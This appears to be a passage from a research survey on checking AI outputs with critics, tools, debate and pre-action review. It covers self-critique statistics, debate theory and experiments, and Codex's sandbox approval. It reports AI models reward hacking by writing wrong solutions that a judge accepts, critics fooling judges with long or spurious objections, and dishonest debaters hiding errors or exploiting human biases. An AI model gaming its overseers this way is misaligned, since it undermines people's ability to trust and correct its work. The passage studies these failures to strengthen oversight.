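Self-checking failed in graph colouring because of false alarms. In a separate test, GPT-4 caught 93.5% of wrong colourings but also rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. Its overall accuracy was 72.4%, less than the 76.4% that a critic rejecting everything would have scored. The loop therefore discarded nearly every right answer and kept going until it ran out of rounds. Self-checking helped in Blocksworld, where the false alarm rate was only 15.5%.

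An exact checker has a false alarm rate of zero, so it never sends a right answer back for revision. The damage rate in the break-even formula is therefore zero, and review can't lower accuracy, however good the generator is. An exact checker can also pick out a single right answer from many wrong ones, which a vote can't do. But repeated attempts have limits. If each attempt at the Game of 24 had an independent 5% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve about 54% of the puzzles. GPT-4 actually solved 28%, so it must have kept failing on some of them.

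Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters much less than having enough guesses and a reliable checker. This fits three of the puzzles, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. Feedback on which move is impossible, and why, can help a model repair a plan that is mostly right.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turned this arrangement into a general design. A language model proposes a plan, and outside critics each check one aspect of it. Their objections go back to the model, which proposes another plan. The model can also translate plans into the format the critics need, help users fill in the details of a vague request, and help experts write the formal description of the world that some critics rely on.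 People check that description once instead of checking every plan.

If the critics are exact, every plan that passes satisfies the conditions they check, but the design doesn't guarantee that the model will ever propose such a plan. Whether a passing plan works also depends on how accurate and complete the formal description is. If the description of a delivery business omits that the warehouse closes on Sundays, a Sunday delivery can pass every check and still fail. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that writing a verifier can take substantial work, and that using a simulator doesn't avoid that because somebody has to write the simulator too.

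Their claim that language models can't plan has held up less well than their design. They reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research, which found that reasoning models plan much better but remain unreliable on larger or disguised problems. An exact checker is still useful for a strong planner because it catches the remaining errors without rejecting any good plans.

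### Searching and running code

Few everyday questions have an exact checker. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for using partial evidence. The model answered, used a tool to check the answer, wrote a criticism based on what the tool returned, and revised. For factual questions, the tool was a web search that returned up to 400 characters from the top page. For mathematics, the model wrote a program to calculate the answer, and the tool ran it and returned the result or an error message.

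The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in percent. In the version without a tool, the model either wrote its own evidence in place of search results or reviewed its program without seeing the result of running it.

| Questions | Tool | Before review | Review with tool | Review without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual) | Search | 51.8 | 62.0 | 55.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual) | Search | 72.9 | 75.1 | 73.5 |
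| HotpotQA (combining facts) | Search | 32.7 | 40.3 | 33.1 |
| GSM8K (maths) | Running code | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP (maths) | Running code | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | Running code | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |

Most of the improvement on factual questions depended on the search, but most of the improvement in mathematics did not depend on running the program. Running a program reveals a crash or an absurd result, but a program that adds two prices when it should subtract them runs without any error. An older OpenAI model's score on SVAMP fell slightly after review, from 84.0% to 80.7%, whether or not it had the tool.

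A developer could instead let the generator search before it answers. When ChatGPT searched first, adding CRITIC's review still raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, though accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 39.1% to 37.9%. The critic's search can still help partly because it comes after the answer, so the critic can look up the specific claim the answer makes.

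The evidence can also improve the next attempt. Gou and colleagues compared revision guided by search results with having software choose the best of several new answers. Both methods used the correct answer to make their decisions. Guided revision scored an average of 3.3 percentage points higher for ChatGPT and 4.5 higher for the older model. This is closer to the Blocksworld result than to the results on the other puzzles. It makes sense for factual questions, because new attempts can't supply a date the model lacks.

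In a third task, the model had to continue a text without being offensive, and the tool was Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 50% fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When the model revised without the tool, the share rose to 22.3%. But the same service both guided the revisions and graded them, so the result shows that the model can use the scores to lower them, and is weaker evidence that people would find the text less offensive.

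### A code reviewer with the whole project

Software companies have people review each proposed change to a program before it takes effect. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that OpenAI trained for this job as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. The critic can run code and read every file in the project's repository, whereas most earlier automated reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code.

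OpenAI first gave GPT-5 this access without any special training. The model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it for code review improved the results further. It makes sense that one change could improve both rates. Suppose a developer edits a function so that it returns nothing when it can't find a customer. Whether that is a bug depends on how the rest of the program handles an empty result. A critic that sees only the edit has to guess, so it will miss the bug in some projects or raise a false alarm in others. A critic with access to the repository can check the code that calls the function.

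OpenAI then chose to miss some bugs in order to raise even fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or often wrong, and it then protects nothing. Their rule is that a comment should have a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an uncaught bug would waste 60 minutes, a developer needs 5 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 15 minutes through distraction and lost trust. A comment that is 50% likely to be right is worth 30 − 5 − 7.5 = 17.5 minutes. If it is only 20% likely to be right, it is worth 12 − 5 − 12 = −5 minutes, so the reviewer should stay silent. But if the bug would waste 600 minutes, even the 20% comment is worth making. A comment about a typo can waste time even when it is certainly correct.

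The best balance is different when a critic supplies rewards for training a code generator. OpenAI accepts many more false alarms in training, since no developer has to read them and the critic can use extra information about what the task requires. Trębacz and colleagues therefore recommend separate critics for training and for everyday review. A generator trained too hard against a critic that objects too often could become overcautious.

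The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud-based coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead authors to change the code, compared with 53% for code written by people. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on code written by its own underlying model. But the comparison covers only the comments the reviewer made, so it can't reveal bugs that the generator and the reviewer both missed. In another test, cutting the reviewer's computing budget reduced the share of known bugs it found more sharply in model-written code than in human-written code. That test used only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it has the same limitation.

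These are OpenAI's own figures for a product it sells. OpenAI also reports, without giving a number, that fewer accepted changes later need bug fixes. It warns that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Inspecting the current state

For an agent, the missing information is often the state of the world after its last few actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested a critic that couldn't observe this state. It read the same history as the agent and could reject each proposed action, but hidden software determined whether the action was possible. An impossible action ended the task, which happened in 67% of attempts at solvable tasks without the critic and 66% with it. The critic mainly added delay, and the share of attempts that ran out of their allotted calls rose from 0.6% to 15.0%.

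The agents could have asked for the current state at any time but did so before only 7.3% of their actions, so the history seldom gave the critic a recent view of it. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of each, and newer ones may check more often. The researchers recommend that software automatically check every action before the agent carries it out. A fatal mistake would then produce an error message instead of taking effect, though they didn't test whether the agents would recover.

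In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that explores a copy of the agent's environment as it was at a given step. The critic's instructions are to check the agent's work against the live state of the apps, take as many steps as it needs, and change nothing. It then approves the work or sends the agent a criticism and a corrected next step.

They compared this critic with other forms of help that rely on the transcript. In reflection, the agent's own model reviews its progress towards the goal. A stronger model can also choose the next action. In memory-based guidance, the agent's own model gives advice using a note that lists mistakes agents made on other tasks. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added for an agent running on Gemma-4-31B. The software intervened either during the run or after it, by rewinding to an earlier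 step.

| Help | Phone-style apps, after / during | Household tasks, after / during | Online shopping, after / during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with a copy of the environment | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| Reflection on the transcript | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |
| Stronger model | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Memory-based guidance | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |

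The critic did better than reflection in four of the six comparisons, most clearly in online shopping, but memory-based guidance beat the critic in all six. Information about the mistakes agents usually make was apparently more useful here than a fresh look at the apps. The two could be combined by giving the critic a list of common mistakes to check for. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The critic, unlike reflection, also supplies a corrected step, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of looking at the apps.

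A critic may also fail to use its access. With Gemma, each review took about three calls to the model, enough for a couple of inspections. With another model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviews averaged only 1.06 calls, which suggests that the critic usually gave its verdict without inspecting anything, despite its instructions. Software could withhold the verdict until the critic has made at least one relevant query.

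Even well-informed help can disrupt an agent that is doing well. On the phone-style apps, every kind of help lowered the average score when it was given at a random point in a run that had succeeded. The drop was as large as 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, though some of it may come from running the task again. Li and colleagues also found that the first visible error tended to come late in a run, while help was most useful around the middle, so a critic that waits for clear evidence of a mistake may act too late.

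Inspecting a copy can't alter the original. In *VeriCUA* (2026), by contrast, a judge has a second component check details in the live application after the agent has finished, and each check starts from the state the previous one left. Opening a message to see whether it was sent, for example, could mark it as read. The judge can answer "uncertain" if the evidence is inconclusive, which is safer than guessing.

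The agent's own account of its work can also sway a critic. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a judge that must list the possible violations before the software lets it see any evidence. In one version, the judge never sees the transcript and works only from recorded screens and files.

A critic that doesn't see the transcript can miss problems, because the final state doesn't record everything that matters. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) examined 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria, of which 411 concerned how the agent worked, such as whether it used the required sources. If an agent guesses a figure correctly without opening the bank statement, the finished report looks the same as if the agent had read it there.

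### Where evidence fails

Tests can miss the fault. If a program fails on 1% of possible inputs, 100 randomly chosen tests have a 63% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails on 0.1%, the chance is below 10%. Developers improve these odds by testing unusual cases, such as an empty shopping basket or a discount of 100%, but they have to think of those cases first.

A single overall score can hide a fault even when the tests cover it. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026), an agent improved a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. Its highest-scoring version scored 0.6774 overall and a gentler version scored 0.6767, a meaningless difference. But the highest-scoring version lowered accuracy in northern forests by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the gentler one. A judge in a separate process, running on the same model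 as the agent, looked at the regional scores and chose the gentler version. The evidence comes mainly from one clean run, but any average can hide a large loss in one part of the data.

A model that misunderstands a request can repeat the error in the checks it writes for its own work. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but the generator writes a program that gives it only on orders over $50. If the same model writes the tests, they may also require a delivery charge on an order of exactly $50, and the faulty program will pass. If the generator misreads 10% of requests and an independent tester would misread a tenth of those in the same way, 1% of programs contain an error that the tests miss. If the tester always repeats the generator's misreading, 10% do.

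*Veritas* (2026) has software write a checking program from the task and its starting state, without a reference solution or the official tests. A program written this way can't copy mistakes from an answer, but it can still reflect a misreading of the task. The project therefore compares each verdict with that of the official tests, which isn't possible for a new task in ordinary use.

The critic must also draw the right conclusion from its evidence. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 only correct solutions to the Game of 24 and asked it to calculate each one before judging it. It got 24 for 81.6% of them but judged only 79.1% to be correct, so it rejected some solutions that it had calculated correctly. Search results leave more room for such mistakes, because a page may be out of date, describe a different person with the same name, or mention the answer only to deny it. When a comparison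 is mechanical, ordinary code can make it so that the critic doesn't have to interpret the result.

Tests can't answer every question, so *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) divides the work between software and a model. The software reconstructs a customer's shopping cart from the recorded tool results to establish what the agent found and changed. The model judges only what the record can't settle, such as the quality of a reply. If a loyal customer asks for a refund two days after the deadline, the database can confirm the dates and the customer's history, but it can't determine how generous the shop should be.

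Strategy raises a further difficulty because the relevant evidence may not exist yet. A company deciding whether to enter a new market can look up its competitors' prices and test whether its website handles the local currency. But no tool can report how those competitors will respond, and the company will find out only after it has made its decision.

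## Debate and assigned challengers

When no tool can settle a question, a developer can have two models argue about it in front of a judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two copies of a model each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to win, and one can win only if the other loses.

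In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge decides between the two places from this one line of argument, without seeing a full comparison.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because a capable opponent would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. They intended debate mainly as a source of rewards during training, after which the model can answer without debating. Many of the experiments below instead hold a debate over each answer without training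 the models, which makes the opponent an internal critic in the ordinary sense.

### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. Suppose the judge is a program that can do only a modest amount of computation. On its own, it can solve only easy problems. If someone gives it a solution, it can also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as the equation x³ + 2x = 33. If an opponent can then attack the solution, the judge can handle even harder problems, and each further exchange extends the range. If the debaters play perfectly and have enough exchanges, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an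 enormous amount of time.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and picks that half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the second range. She next claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob picks 14–15, and Alice has to name 15. The judge only has to check that her numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range of a million numbers, the same method takes about 20 steps instead of a million checks.

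*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how much of a debate's transcript the judge has to inspect. For essentially the same class of problems, the number of bits the judge must read grows logarithmically with the question's length, so doubling the length adds a small, fixed amount of reading.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit a picture showed. The programs revealed single pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the programs couldn't fake a pixel, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a judge can decide whether to believe debaters who argue in ordinary language and can make things up.

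### Errors that nobody can find

The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument for it goes wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this to be a serious problem when they ran debates between people about physics questions.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a large number that is known to be the product of smaller ones, although nobody knows which. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors and supports this with a standard test. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater also says that some step in the honest proof must be wrong,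 though he can't tell which. The judge therefore hears two arguments, and each has an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake but can't point to it.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could detect this trick, because factoring is known to be hard and the honest proof is easy to check. Dishonest arguments were harder to detect in their physics debates. A dishonest debater defends a wrong answer by adding claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right but has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Among ten such claims, about five are likely to be false, and neither debater knows which. By assuming all of them, the dishonest debater can defend almost anything.

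Spot checks don't help much with long arguments. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is fatally wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If he misses it, the steps he checked look just like those of an honest argument. The honest debater may also know the answer from long experience but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layman could verify.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her conclusion into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the factoring example, Bob could give each of the two claims a 50% chance. Alice can't show that either figure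 is too low unless she knows where the factors are, so hiding the error from everyone no longer helps her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing than she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Suppose her conclusion requires 100 claims to be true, and they all are. If Bob gives each claim a 97% chance and treats them as independent, the conclusion's probability is only about 5%, and Alice may be unable to show that 97% is too low for any single claim. If her conclusion needs only 80 of the 100 claims, the same estimates make it almost certain.

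The proofs also assume that people could check a written proof of the right answer, whether that answer is yes or no, and that training brings the debaters close to their best strategies. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by how that preprint defined stability. To keep the judge from being fooled, the protocol rejects fragile arguments, including correct ones. This is a serious limitation if many important conclusions have no sturdier argument. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either short or robust enough.

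### Copies that exchange answers

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a method with no judge and no assigned sides. In multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After one or more rounds, software takes the most common answer. The goal is a better answer, and the copies are free to agree.

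Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of debate's benefit comes from the discussion and how much from having several answers. They model each AI copy's belief as a set of counts. Suppose five copies each start with six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, which gives each a 60% chance of answering correctly. Every copy then adds all five answers to its counts. If three answers are right, each copy has nine counts for the right answer and six for the wrong one, which is still 60%. If four are right, the belief rises to 10/15, or about 67%. If only two are right, it falls to 8/15, or about 53%.

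On average, three of the five answers are right, so the expected belief after the round is

(6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 60%.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. The copies' confidence in the right answer is another example. Depending on luck, a round of discussion can make them more confident in the right answer or the wrong one, but on average it doesn't move them toward either.

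Voting, by contrast, raises accuracy. With five independent answers that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68.3% of the time. If the copies in this example debate for one round before voting, the figure falls slightly, to about 67.5%. Debate leaves their average belief unchanged, but they are more likely to be wrong together because they have all read the same five answers.

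Choi and colleagues then compared voting with debate on seven question sets, using five copies of a small model. The table shows average accuracy in percent for the version of debate in which every copy reads all the others' answers.

| Method | Answers generated per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote | 5 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds, then vote | 15 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
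| Debate, three rounds, then vote | 20 | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds, then vote | 30 | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Much of Qwen's result comes from simple arithmetic questions, where a vote got 99% right, two rounds of debate got 76%, and three rounds got 67%. On the other six collections, Qwen scored 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with two rounds of debate, while Llama still did about 2.5 points better with voting. Debate did better on some subjects, including professional medicine, but never by nearly enough to justify three times as many answers.

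#### What the model leaves out

The martingale result requires the average belief of the copies an agent reads to equal the agent's own belief, which is true for identical copies that all see each other. If a strong model reads the answers of weaker ones, its belief should fall on average, while theirs should rise.

A more important assumption is that the copies count answers and ignore the quality of the reasoning. In the example above, a wrong answer with an obvious slip in the second line has as much influence as a right answer with a clean derivation. If models can tell good arguments from bad ones, copies should switch to right answers more often than to wrong ones, and belief in the right answer should rise. This was the original hope for debate, and the theorem doesn't rule it out, because it covers only the case where copies ignore the reasoning. The experiments suggest that the hope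 mostly fails for these small models.

Accuracy can also drift downwards. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat over the rounds. But on simple arithmetic, a single copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time, while five copies that debated for three rounds and then voted were right only 67% of the time, as mentioned above. This suggests that wrong answers were sometimes more persuasive than right ones.

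Choi and colleagues tested how much an upward drift in accuracy would help by having software lock an agent's answer once it was correct, so that its peers could no longer change it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in ordinary debate. Like the aided tests that Huang and colleagues criticised, this method requires knowing the answer in advance. A realistic substitute is to have agents keep an answer that matches the majority. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below a plain vote.

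*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the analysis to models trained to use each other's criticism. Their expected accuracy does rise with each round, but the total gain grows only logarithmically. In the counting example, the first round adds five answers to ten counts, the next adds five to 15, and the one after that adds five to 20, so each round moves beliefs less. The copies also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Accuracy can therefore rise for a round or two and then fall.

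*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) summarises several evaluations, including one by Smit and colleagues, which found that debate doesn't reliably beat a single model with a good prompt or repeated independent answers. When the methods use equal compute, either can do better, depending on how much compute is available. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) finds that debate beats voting only slightly on average, because its failures on some questions nearly cancel its successes on others. Developers would gain more by using debate only on the questions it helps, but those are hard to identify in advance.

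Giving copies of the same model different instructions doesn't change much either. Choi and colleagues assigned the copies roles such as doctor and psychologist for medical questions, and debate scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting. On school-level maths problems, where the roles were mathematician, lawyer, economist and programmer, debate scored 80.3% after two rounds, compared with 93.7% for voting.

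### How well judges do

The natural comparison for debate before a separate judge is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Early experiments used questions about a long story that the debaters could quote but the judge could not read. Under these conditions, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael describes a later experiment that trained the debaters. Of the arrangements tested, only debate made judges significantly more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

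An opponent in a debate can quote the passage that a consultant left out, which gives the judge missing evidence. These results therefore don't show that debate helps a judge reason. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read everything. Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, found mixed results in mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem.

Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that judges did worse with a consultant in experiments that assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A model in ordinary use argues for the answer it thinks is right, so its advice should be better than that consultant's.

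*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. The judge sees the problem and the proposed answer. The generator defends its own answer, and the critic may agree or disagree. The table shows how much adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The measure, macro-F1, gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

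| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be chance. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected right answers about as often as before. The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so it depends partly on the prompt's wording.

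Elasky and colleagues explain the split by arguing that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. If a critic says that a program crashes on an empty list, the judge can check this by tracing the program on that input, even if it would never have thought of the case itself. A judge that only notes the critic's disagreement has to decide whom to trust. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges checked the answers far less often once a critic had spoken. Adding a weak critic can therefore replace the judge's own checking instead of supplementing it.

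Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up that adds mathematics, again found gains for all but the weakest pairings. A developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic.

The judge did no measurably better after an exchange of rebuttals than after a single criticism, so this kind of review needs much less computation than a full debate. The result also casts some doubt on how far the complexity analogy applies to present models, since in theory the power of debate comes from its many rounds.

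Weaker judges may do better when models try to agree than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus that the judge can check. With the weakest judges, this method scored on average 6.3% better than debate, but with two stronger groups of judges it scored 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The evidence comes from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

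#### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, and neither had private evidence. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general subject, and each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

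Accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two claims, though correcting so many mistaken beliefs is a real achievement. When the researchers asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. This change was not statistically significant, though the researchers take it as a sign that the correction carried over. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, worked best and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

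Language models gained less as judges from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Both models already judged most claims correctly before the debates, so a debater defending a false claim had many chances to overturn a correct verdict. The break-even condition for self-critique also applies to debate.

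Rhetoric can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies or rearranging them so that early information would dominate. On average, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether or not that side was right.

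None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own, probably because too few people saw each one. The researchers also kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one language model, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. On the other hand, nobody had trained these debaters to win. Reinforcement learning would reward any technique that moves verdicts and would find some that the researchers didn't think of. Two trained debaters might cancel out each other's rhetoric, but the study manipulated only one side at a time.

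#### Training with debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate in its original role as a source of rewards. A model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve hard mathematical problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The training never used the correct answers. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solution also played a critic, who attacked it before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, so if six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

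In ordinary training, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate's greater advantage is that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

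This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of exploitation by default. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. A word limit prevents one kind of exploitation, but it also leaves the critic too little room to explain a complicated error properly.

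### Told to object

Debate training rewards the critic for objecting. A simpler way to get disagreement is to instruct someone to disagree. Organisations call this person a devil's advocate, and researchers studied the role long before language models. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups working on business strategy and found that those with an assigned devil's advocate made better recommendations than those that sought consensus. However, members of the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept its result.

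In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned objectors with people who sincerely held a minority view. The sincere dissenters led others to think more widely and come up with more original ideas. Assigned objectors were less effective, and hearing one could lead people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. The two lines of research are compatible, since an assigned critic seems to be better than none and a sincere one better still.

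Part of the reason may be that sincere disagreement is itself evidence. Suppose 10% of an agent's plans are faulty, and a critic who is free to agree objects to 80% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones. When this critic objects, the chance that the plan is faulty rises from 10% to 47%, before anyone has read the objection. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so its objection alone leaves the chance at 10%. Only the content of the objection can change that, so somebody has to check it. If nobody does, the developer can either ignore all the objections or let them damage sound plans.

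Language models readily follow an instruction to disagree. Qian had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions about political and social opinions and varied the tone they were told to use. The models reported strong agreement with each other in 71% to 96% of replies when the instructions were friendly, and in 10% to 19% when they were hostile. Yet in each arrangement, more than 92% of final answers were the same as the initial ones, so objections in a transcript don't show that any model has reconsidered its position. Because the questions have no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the objections were good or whether the models should have changed their minds.

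Critics told to find faults often invent them on questions with right answers. GPT-3.5 did this when Huang and colleagues told it to find problems with a correct calculation about yogurt, and CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs when its settings favoured longer lists. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critics were free to agree, and they didn't lead the judge to reject more right answers. That experiment didn't include a critic told to disagree, so it doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from the freedom to agree. Permission to agree may not be enough in debate training. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still received more reward whenever the judge rejected one.

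Models can also give in too easily. Qian cites earlier experiments in which models abandoned correct answers when a partner pushed back with invalid arguments. Carro and colleagues found something similar when judges discussed a case together. In panels of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judge who was right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the effect was reversed.

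A developer can guard against both failures by separating the challenger's role from the decision. The challenger can argue as forcefully as possible, but it has to name a specific fault, such as an input on which a program fails or a clause that a refund would violate. A judge that didn't write the answer, or a tool if one exists, can check whether the fault is real and leave the answer unchanged if it isn't.

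## Reviewing an agent's action before it runs

An agent's wrong action can take effect immediately, whereas a wrong answer does no damage until somebody relies on it. Pre-action review happens after the agent proposes an action and before the software carries it out. The agent has to wait for the verdict, so there is seldom time for a long debate. The reviewer usually decides only whether this action should run.

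### One action through the gate

By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit one project folder and run local commands but can't use the internet. If it needs to download a missing component to repair a program, it has to request approval. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's guide to its reviewer, Codex also has to request approval to edit files outside the project folder, run commands that need wider permissions or visit a website for the first time. Actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review.

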